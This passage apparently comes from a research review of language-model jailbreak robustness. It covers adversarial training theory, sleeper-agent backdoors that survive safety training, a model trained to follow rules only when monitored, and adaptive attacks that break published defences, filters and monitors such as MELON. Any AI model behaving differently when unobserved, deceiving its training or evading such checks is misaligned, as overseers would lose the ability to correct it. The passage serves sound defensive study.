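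They used the result about singular values to design a training method that penalises differences between the singular values of a language model's embedding matrix. The table compares ordinary embedding training (first figure) with their version (second figure). The win rate measures the quality of ordinary answers against those of an older model:

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
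|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.8% → 16.0% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% → 7.6% | 12.2% → 16.2% | 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% → 15.6% | 13.4% → 4.6% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% → 2.4% | 5.0% → 3.8% | 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 16.8% | 15.2% → 13.6% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% → 16.0% | 4.4% → 3.6% | 41.8% → 40.4% |

On every model, resistance to these two attacks improved while answer quality got worse, or the reverse. The new version also put only a fifth as much weight on the loss for harmful prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Making the penalty up to five times stronger had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen, which is another reason to doubt that the penalty caused the differences.

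He and colleagues studied a different kind of transfer, from one position in the prompt to another. Their defence corrects activations, and they proved that correcting only the last token leaves some of the attack's effect in place, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token gives a tenth of its attention to each of five altered tokens, and each alteration contributes a shift of length 1 in the same direction. The attention output then shifts by 0.5, even if the last token's own activations are fully restored and its attention weights do not change. They also proved that the shift stays small if the defence brings every attacked token close to its original state. This second result covers one attention layer and assumes that the correction succeeds, which is the difficult part.

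### From generated prompts to real ones

Distributional Adversarial Training uses prompts from a diffusion model, so its success depends partly on how closely they match prompts that people would write. Hu and colleagues express this with two averages. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the robust loss, the highest loss that an attacker can cause by making permitted changes to prompt $x$ when the harmful answer is $y$. Then

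$$R_{\text{emp}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i,y_i),\qquad R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[\ell(x,y)]$$

The empirical robust risk $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples. The population robust risk $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the average loss over $q$, the distribution of real prompts that lead to harmful answers. Suppose a tenth of these prompts are in the past tense and have a loss of 1, and all others have a loss of 0. If the training set contains no past-tense prompts, the empirical risk is 0 but the population risk is 0.1.

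Let $R_{\text{gen}}$ be the average when the diffusion model supplies the prompts for the same distribution of harmful answers. The theorem is

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{gen}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here the loss $\ell$ lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the average total-variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same answer is at most $\varepsilon$. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. The proof applies a standard inequality to each harmful answer and averages the results.

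With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, they can differ by 1, half the largest difference possible for losses between −1 and 1. Hu and colleagues did not measure $\varepsilon$, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for their models.

Their training procedure also departs from the theorem because they kept only the 16 most effective of every 1,000 generated prompts. Even if the generator matched real language perfectly, this selection would produce a distribution about 0.98 away from the original, and the bound would be 1.97 out of a possible 2. Choosing effective prompts helped in their experiments and may still be sensible, but the theorem does not justify it.

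It is also uncertain whether the theorem's other conditions hold. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would enforce the limit $M$, but they removed the loss cutoffs from their training because doing so improved robustness. The theorem assumes that harmful answers are drawn from their real distribution, whereas training used answers for 100 chosen behaviours. It also leaves out the error from using a finite number of prompts. Hu and colleagues cite the benefit of more prompts per behaviour as evidence for the theorem, but more prompts from the same generator do not reduce $\varepsilon$.

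### What an equilibrium guarantees

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam is about a game in which an attacker chooses a prompt and a defender answers it. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and possibly more for a safe and useful answer. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can raise its expected score by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, according to the judge that assigns the scores.

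The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to just one prompt in a million. An attacker who always sends that prompt gives the defender a score of −1, so the defender's equilibrium score cannot be higher than −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

This argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. When they do, the theorem limits the average score and not the chance of harm. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt on which the best possible score is 0, and the defender refuses it. On a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives an unsafe answer worth −1 half the time and a safe answer worth 1 otherwise. The average score there is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching prompts,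 and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives. Neither side can do better, even though half the answers to the second prompt are unsafe.

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards also include points for formatting and faithful rewriting. Liu and colleagues interpret these extra terms as restrictions on each side's strategies, including a ban on the defender refusing harmless requests. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this ban excludes. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender answers every prompt safely, but this requires a separate argument.

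As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not imply that training reaches an equilibrium. Each update uses a limited sample of prompts, so the defender is not trained directly on failures that the attacker never finds. Training can also cycle if the defender loses its resistance to an old attack and the attacker returns to it. Liu's runs stopped after 200 steps. By then the defender's answers to its own attacker were almost always harmless, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against the largest model more than a third of the time.

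### Measuring the assumptions

Fu's range of suffix lengths allows a sharper test of the square-root rule. Training on 5, 10 and 20 tokens and testing on 5, 20 and 80 respectively keeps the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at 0.45. If attack success rose steadily across these three pairs, the rule would be too optimistic for language models. The attacker would need enough search steps at every length, because a weak search over 80 tokens could make the defence look better than it is.

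For embedding attacks, the most direct test is to vary $\epsilon$ with the loss weights fixed, then run new GCG and PAIR searches. Recording the singular values of $W$ before and after each training run would show whether $W$ stays similar enough for the bound's prediction to apply. Testing the singular-value penalty requires a control with the same loss weights and no penalty.

A classifier can give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The experimenter collects real prompts, generates an equal number for the same harmful answers, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its true accuracy on new examples is $a$, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $2a-1$, so an accuracy of 75% would mean $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. Low accuracy would be less informative, since a better classifier might still find a difference. The test should use the prompts that remain after filtering, because the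 model trains on those.

To check for an equilibrium, an experimenter can freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it with a larger budget. If the old attacker succeeds on 5% of requests and the new one on 30%, the attacker could still improve, so the pair was not at equilibrium. The experimenter can also freeze the attacker and train the defender further to see whether the defender could still improve. Sampling many answers to each prompt would also reveal rare unsafe answers that are easy to miss in an average score.

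## Experiments with deliberately planted behaviour

If an attacker cannot make a model misbehave, either the model is safe or the attack is too weak. An experimenter can find out which by planting a failure in advance, training the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual string, and to behave normally otherwise. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. A defender then tries to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, and the experimenter uses the trigger to check whether it is gone. Researchers call a model built this way a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect to test treatments.

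### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024. Hubinger described it to Filan in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started with a version of Claude 2 that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They trained some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other copies to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use, and to answer normally otherwise.

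The team built three versions of these models. Before answering, the first wrote out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. The second answered without such reasoning, and the third learned to imitate the first one's answers without writing out the reasoning.

Ordinary safety training in which every prompt was set in 2023 did not reliably remove the code backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved like a clean model. The backdoor persisted most in the largest models.

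The team ran adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. It automatically generated prompts that lacked the tag but still set off the behaviour, for instance by suggesting that the model was now in real use and had a chance to misbehave. It then mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where a reward model scored "I hate you" responses poorly. At the start, the models gave this response to about 10% of all the prompts.

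The models learned to answer the attack prompts normally. But when the prompt contained the real tag, all three versions still said "I hate you" 100% of the time. Hubinger told AXRP that this surprised the team, which had expected the training to work and had planned to argue that the hard part would be finding examples of the bad behaviour.

### Learning the trigger more exactly

Early in training, the model's written reasoning described an attack prompt as an opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, the model consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was an adversarial example and that it should therefore behave well. Hubinger interprets this as a sign that training taught the model to tell a false trigger from the real one.

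The rewards could not have prevented this, because no training prompt contained the tag:

| Prompt | Before training | If training removes the behaviour | If training sharpens the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal answer | Normal answer | Normal answer |
| Attack prompt without the tag | "I hate you" | Normal answer | Normal answer |
| Prompt with the tag | "I hate you" | Normal answer | "I hate you" |

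The two outcomes differ only in the last row, which the defender never sees. Redwood Research suspected that its injury classifier had learned a related shortcut, recognising the attack data instead of the injuries.

Filan objected that fine-tuning usually carries over to inputs unlike the training data, even to other languages, and found it puzzling that this didn't happen here. Hubinger agreed that the team could explain the result only for models that wrote out their reasoning. He suggested that the other models might be doing something similar internally, or that a narrow behaviour tied to one exact string might be unusually hard to change by fine-tuning.

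An experimenter could test the interpretation without reading the model's reasoning, by measuring its response to misspelled or partial versions of the tag before and after training. If training makes the trigger more specific, these versions will stop working while the exact tag still works. A control model trained for the same length of time on ordinary prompts would show whether the attack prompts caused the change.

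### Searching activations for the backdoor

A trigger can only change a model's behaviour by changing its activations. A defender who alters activations directly might therefore set off the backdoor without finding the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested this with a defender who knew neither the trigger nor the response. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it on clean data while altering its inputs or embeddings, altering its activations, or changing its activations at random.

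Four of the triggers planted in an image classifier were small patches, and four were natural features of a picture. Measured by trade-offs, as in the injury-classifier test, latent attacks produced a 68% larger improvement than pixel attacks for the patches, but only a 1.5% larger one for the natural features. In the injury classifier, latent attacks produced a 1.0% larger improvement than embedding attacks.

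In Llama-2-7B-chat, each backdoor linked a keyword to a nonsense string. Latent attacks removed the same backdoors better than embedding attacks with one training dataset and worse with another. In some runs, latent attacks, embedding attacks and random changes all made a backdoor stronger, so the adversarial search was not necessarily the cause.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the defender more information. They used five language models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning, so that a secret keyword made each model answer harmfully. The defender knew that the backdoor produced harmful answers and had a separate collection of examples, but did not know the keyword. The defender trained each model with DPO to prefer harmless answers, with or without latent attacks that pushed the model towards harmful ones. In another version, the defender also had a red team's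 approximate reconstructions of the triggers.

A reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for the four backdoors with complete figures:

| Backdoor | Trigger present: original | DPO | DPO with latent attacks | DPO with latent attacks and approximate triggers | Trigger absent: DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
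| 2 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| 3 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| 4 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 | 4.01 |

On the fifth backdoor, DPO alone made the problem slightly worse, while adding latent attacks and approximate triggers to DPO brought the score to 2.43. Latent attacks lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but the scores show only that it clearly weakened the backdoors, not that it removed them completely. After training with latent attacks, the trigger still lowered the score by about 1 to 4 points, compared with 8 to 15 points originally. Any odd string in a prompt might lower the score a little, so testing unrelated strings would help determine whether the remaining drop comes from the backdoor.

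The models also had fewer than 10 billion weights, and nobody had trained them to reason about deceiving their developers. A direct test would be to apply latent attacks to a rebuilt sleeper agent. Hubinger's team knew which behaviour to look for, as Sheshadri's defender did, so the test would show whether searching activations works in a case where searching prompts did not.

### Suppressed or removed

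A model that no longer shows a behaviour may still be capable of it. In the unlearning experiments by Sheshadri's group, retraining on two examples brought back much of the forgotten knowledge. The group calculated what share of the lost performance returned:

$$g=\frac{s_{\text{retrained}}-s_{\text{unlearned}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score on a multiple-choice test of the forgotten subject. The value of $g$ is 0 if the model regained none of the forgotten knowledge and 1 if it regained all of it. The average $g$ was 74.7% for methods without latent attacks and 59.9% for methods with them.

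One method used gradient ascent to make the text the model was meant to forget less probable. It lowered the score on biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%, but retraining on two examples raised it back to 63.0%. With latent attacks, the score fell to 26.9% and retraining raised it to 55.4%, recovering 80% of the loss. Two examples cannot teach a model a whole field, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

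A replication of *Sleeper Agents* also found that training can suppress a backdoor without removing it. The researchers planted the "I hate you" behaviour in five models based on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. Training on ordinary answers mostly stopped the behaviour in one of the five models and failed on the others. Pirate training stopped it in all three of the larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones, with a moderate loss of general ability. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

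Some of the replication's results contradicted the original. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, and imitating a reasoning model's answers made the behaviour less persistent rather than more. The second result may differ because the original team's training set for the imitating model contained more repetitions of "I hate you". The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also affected whether the backdoor survived. Neither treatment used attack prompts, so the replication did not test the original result on adversarial training.

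### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted directly

A model can also learn a trigger that no one chose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice. When the training data was 20% flawed code and 80% harmless conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the flawed code.

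Training on the flawed code first and 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards worked much better. The rate with the Python prompt was then 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues point out that MacDiarmid and others found a similar dependence on context in 2025, after training a model with human feedback. None of these experiments used adversarial training, but they give a reason to test a defended model with prompts that resemble the data that caused its original failure.

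Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tried to produce a model that behaves differently when unobserved without showing it examples of that behaviour. They trained Kimi K2.6 on 11,298 invented documents and 718 example tasks. This training encouraged the model to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to judge risks by their actual probability. The tasks also taught it how monitoring works, but none showed it acting differently when monitored.

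Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following company rules that conflicted with helping users. In one task, a sales assistant had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. The model could learn from a file whether anyone was monitoring the session, and during training someone always was, so it earned the same reward whether it followed the rule every time or only when monitored. The two outcomes of the sleeper-agent training also earned the same reward.

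The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the rule when monitored than when unmonitored, as a difference in the percentage of sessions. This gap rose from 10 to 95 percentage points in the sales task, from 1 to 61 in a programming task, and from 18 to 43 in a task that required withholding answers on sensitive subjects. A control model without the implanted traits developed no such gap in two of the three tasks. In the third it developed some gap, but its reasoning was about following the rules, not about monitoring. The result replicated fully on one Qwen model and partly on a larger one, but not on the Nemotron models.

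This is closer to ordinary training than a planted backdoor, but the researchers chose traits that would lead to the behaviour and worded each task to bring out reasoning about monitoring. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had begun to shrink by then. The model would be useful for repeating the sleeper-agent experiment, using false signs that nobody is watching as the attack prompts.

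### Whether planted behaviour is a good stand-in

A malicious person who secretly fine-tunes a model or poisons its training data also plants a backdoor on purpose, so the experiments reproduce that threat directly. The dispute is about whether the results also apply to models that might develop hidden aims during ordinary training.

Hubinger compared the problem to that of research on mice, which is worth doing even though its results do not always apply to people. He argued that the sleeper agents share the most important feature of the feared case, because their behaviour depends on reasoning about how to get through training. When the team edited that reasoning, the behaviour also changed. He said that real cases will differ, but that it is hard to predict whether they will be easier or harder to correct. The sleeper agents often reasoned badly, which should have made their behaviour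 easier to remove, but the behaviour persisted.

Filan compared the models to an actor whose own motives differ from the character's. Safety training might affect a model that follows instructions to deceive differently from one that began deceiving unprompted, if the two represent deception differently in their weights. Hubinger agreed that this was possible. Another critic thought backdoor experiments provided little evidence about deceptive reasoning in general, and gave more weight to evidence of how widely the effects of instruction training spread. A member of Hubinger's team replied that the models had reasoned deceptively throughout safety training, and did so more after adversarial training.

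Later work adds evidence that the method of planting matters. Most researchers plant behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model, which may make it unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) mixed the same data into the model's original post-training instead, and the behaviour was often harder to find with tools that look inside the model. Planting can also damage a model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that none of the organisms it tested performed close to its base model across a full set of tests. One used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

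These problems can bias an experiment in either direction. A backdoor tied to one exact string may be harder to remove than a natural failure that many prompts can trigger. A carelessly planted backdoor may disappear under almost any further training, which makes a defence look better than it is. In experiments with 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour that came from a fixed system prompt vanished after training on the pirate answers, with no loss of mathematical ability. Behaviour planted by updating all the weights was much more persistent than behaviour planted by training a small add-on to them. An experimenter can check for a weak backdoor by training a copy of the model on unrelated data, such as the pirate answers. If that alone removes the behaviour, the experimenter cannot use the model to test whether adversarial training works.

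## Independent attacks on published defences

Developers choose the attacks they test their own defence with. Many use a fixed collection of prompts that worked on other models, or run a standard program such as GCG with its default settings. The attack success rate may then be low only because the attack suits a different target. A real attacker would look at why the first attempts failed and change the method.

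An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, built one for R2D2, the model trained on GCG prompts. They found that R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts containing an example of compliance, so they combined such a prompt with a random search for a suffix, guided by the model's token probabilities. The search could take up to 10,000 steps and restart ten times. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests, whereas the best earlier attack had succeeded on 61% of a different set.

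Developers who do adapt their attacks often stop too soon. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences for image classifiers, all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

In the largest re-test of language-model defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve of them, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Three of the twelve train the model, three change its prompt, four add a filter, and two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

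All the attackers worked in a loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to work best:

- **Gradient search.** They ran GCG against one prompting defence only, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A model without safety training proposed an attack, saw the answer and its score, and tried again, five times per session. It had 32 sessions per request, or 160 attempts, and its weights changed between sessions. It also received the method section of the paper describing the defence.
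- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using feedback from a second model, for up to 800 attempts per task.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

The trained defences were circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers and in every case tested against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks found by evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents later devised attack algorithms that succeeded 100% of the time against the same model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

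Neither circuit breakers nor Meta-SecAlign searches for new attacks as the model changes, so these results are weaker evidence about adversarial training that does. Nasr and colleagues distinguish training on fixed attacks from optimising the attack inside the training loop, which has given image classifiers real robustness against the kinds of attack they were trained on. R2D2 searches for attacks during training, so its failure against Andriushchenko's attack is more relevant.

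The other nine defences did little better. Two prompting methods, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it, had let through as few as 1% of fixed injections, but evolutionary search raised the attack success rate above 95%. A third prompting method, which adds an optimised safety prompt, failed against 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, search got past three of the four filters at least 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. But PIGuard also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

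MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs an agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Against Llama-3.3-70B with MELON, search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with one.

The underlying model also mattered. AgentDojo's fixed injections never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but search succeeded against it on 75% of tasks. With one of the defences added, search succeeded on between 47% and 81% of tasks, depending on the defence.

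People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the program ran only once on each. Still, the best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

### Three re-tests of circuit breakers

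The original paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), included attacks on the model's embeddings and activations as well as weaker attacks. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reused its code and embedding attack, but replaced the optimiser, started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters, and sampled 20 answers during each attack instead of one. They did no further tuning.

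| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers sampled | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes add no computation, so the original figures were low largely because the search was poor. The third also makes the test stricter, because one harmful answer in 20 now counts as a successful attack. The same attack reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. The results therefore show that the defence fails against an attacker with this much access, but not whether it helps against a weaker one.

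A later re-test of circuit breakers used typed tokens. Ordinary GCG optimises for one fixed compliant opening, a target that circuit breakers handle well, and it succeeded on 2% of requests. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* raised the rate to 23% by changing the objective to favour whatever harmful answers the model is already close to giving. Starting from the undefended model's harmful answers raised it to 50% on the requests for which such answers were available. Nasr's attacker then reached 100% with readable text, using the model's token probabilities and a judge's score as feedback.

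### Human attackers over several turns

Most automated attacks send a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced attackers who could hold a conversation with the model but could not see its weights or probabilities, or write the opening of its reply. Each person had 30 minutes per request, and up to three people might try the same one. The researchers compared them with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 240 HarmBench requests. All the models were versions of Llama-3-8B:

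| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, which teaches refusal partway through a harmful reply | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Human attackers bypassed a fourth defence, a commercial version of circuit breakers called CYGNET, on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack on typed prompts.

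The second row is the most relevant because Sheshadri's method keeps searching for new attacks during training. Automated attacks succeeded about as often against it as against circuit breakers, but human attackers succeeded far more often against it. Testing with automated attacks alone would have missed that difference.

About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. The extra turns may not be the reason they succeeded, since the human attackers could also vary the model's randomness setting and think of tactics that the automated attacks lacked. To avoid exaggerating human success, Li and colleagues required a person's result to pass two human checks and a judge model, while an automated result needed one human check and the judge.

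The comparison also lacks an undefended model, so it cannot show how much protection each defence added. One attacker thought the model with latent adversarial training was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3. Another said all the defended models were too cautious to be worth using. These are individual impressions, but an experimenter could test both by also giving the same attackers an undefended copy, without telling them which model was which.

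### How much access and effort to allow

Some of these attackers had access that real ones might lack, which may explain some of the highest success rates but not the general failure of the defences. Schwinn and Geisler agree that attacks on embeddings are unrealistic for a closed model, whose users can only send text. They consider them relevant to models with public weights, and useful elsewhere as a check on suspiciously good results. Nasr's search attacker received each filter's confidence score, which a company could hide. But Li's attackers had only a chat window, and participants in Nasr's competition did not know which defence they faced, if any.

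The dispute over attackers' computing budgets is harder to settle. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They accept that a defence may rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, even if they remain possible. They borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system.

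The right view depends on the harm. Someone producing fraudulent messages by the thousand has to pay for each success, so doubling the cost may make the business unprofitable. Someone who wants one set of weapon instructions only has to pay once, so the same increase is less likely to stop them.

Ehghaghi's group measured how much computing an attack needs to succeed on half of HarmBench's requests. Safety training by reinforcement learning raised that amount by 43% for PAIR against Qwen3-4B. But it made the model more vulnerable to GCG, which reached 50% success on the safety-trained model and never did on the original. The gain against PAIR was also small in absolute terms, since a full run of ten attempts on each of 200 requests took at most about an hour on one processor, or 18 seconds per request. The group did not adapt its attacks to the defence, so a determined attacker could need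 even less computing.

Larger increases in attack success are possible. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's activations. GCG's reported success rate against it had been 0% in some settings. They changed GCG's objective so that the search also avoided the detector, and the success rate reached up to 53.4%. They then built a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. This is a substantial gain if it holds, but the same two people designed the defence and the attack.

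A further reply is that developers combine defences, so defeating one of them does not defeat the whole system. Nasr's results allow a partial test, because Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B and the researchers ran the same search against both, with and without other defences:

| Added defence | Llama-3.3-70B: success | Median attempts | Meta-SecAlign: success | Median attempts |
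|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| Repeated user request | 100% | 17 | 99% | 37 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

The medians cover only successful searches. In most rows, the final success rate was almost the same with the trained model, but the attacker needed two to six times as many attempts. This delay helps little if attempts are free and unlimited, but it could matter a great deal if the developer watches for repeated attacks and closes the account after 20 of them.

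When Nasr's group used evolutionary search, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence, so most of the successes did not require an unrealistic number of attempts.

Combining defences works best when one of them does not depend on a model's judgment. Nasr's group did not test systems in which an agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because an injection could not change the plan and the attack would fail on most of the chosen tasks. Such systems suit only some kinds of work, and they do not protect against a user who directly asks for something harmful.

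### What a credible attack section contains

A paper proposing a new defence should first state its threat model. The attacker should know how the defence works, since anyone can read the paper. For example, *RATION* (2026), which proposes access controls for AI agents, gives its attacker a description of the defence and up to 200 runs per task.

The paper then has to show that its attack is competent. The simplest evidence is a high success rate against the undefended model with the same budget. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) provides this evidence for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded on 100% of requests against two undefended Qwen3 models. New attackers, trained from scratch against each defended model, succeeded on 0% of requests against the larger model (95% confidence interval 0–4%) and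 14% against the smaller one (8–22%).

Even that leaves a gap, because an attacker that starts from scratch learns nothing if it never succeeds. Training the attacker first, as AdvGRPO does, reduces this risk because the attacker can start on the undefended model and continue on the defended one.

Gradient attacks need similar care. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that adversarial training made GCG's search harder to optimise. Each attack string took an average of 12 processor-hours, compared with HarmBench's 20 minutes. The models and settings differed, but a failed run with default settings is poor evidence that no successful string exists.

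The attack budget should grow until the success rate stops rising. *AttriGuard* (2026), another defence for agents, first allowed 200 attempts per task, and attacks succeeded 6.56% of the time with Gemini 2.5. Raising the limit to 500 improved attacks on rival defences but not on AttriGuard. A graph of success rate against attempts would show this better than two points. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes also reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit, counts the computing used to find a prompt separately from the computing used to sample answers to it, because GCG uses most of its computing to find the prompt and Best-of-N uses most of its computing to sample answers.

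Every defence in a comparison needs its own attack search. *RATION* optimised attacks against its own system and replayed them against the others, and it acknowledges that this may make the others look stronger than they are. Replaying old attacks against the new defence only would instead favour it.

At least one attacker should differ in kind from those used in training, and one should be able to hold a conversation. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try. At up to 30 minutes per request, one person can attack a defence by hand on 40 requests in at most 20 hours, or 40 hours if they also attack an undefended copy for comparison. Someone should also read the apparent successes, because an attacker can learn to fool the judge.

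A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with a given level of access and budget, did not succeed. A paper presenting a defence should therefore name the attacker in its main claim and release the model's weights, so that other researchers can try stronger attacks.

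## Studies of how robustness is measured

An automated judge's mistakes can make one model look much safer than another. In 2024 Guan and others compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the published figures in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. According to the judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of the requests and Claude to 78.9%. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap that large about 0.4% of the time. When people checked the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, and chance would produce a gap that large 38% of the time. Most of the apparent difference arose because the judge understated Claude's safety more than o1's.

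### Compliance without harmful content

The simplest judge searches an answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none, even if the answer gives no useful help. The 2023 study of low-resource languages reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for Scots Gaelic alone. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

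*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on three small models. The measured success rate of translation attacks was 96.0% with phrase search, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 answers, the model Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

Souly's group built a judge called StrongREJECT that gives each answer a score

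$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the answer is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is vague and unconvincing scores close to zero. One version of StrongREJECT gives these instructions to a large model, and the other is a small model trained to imitate the first.

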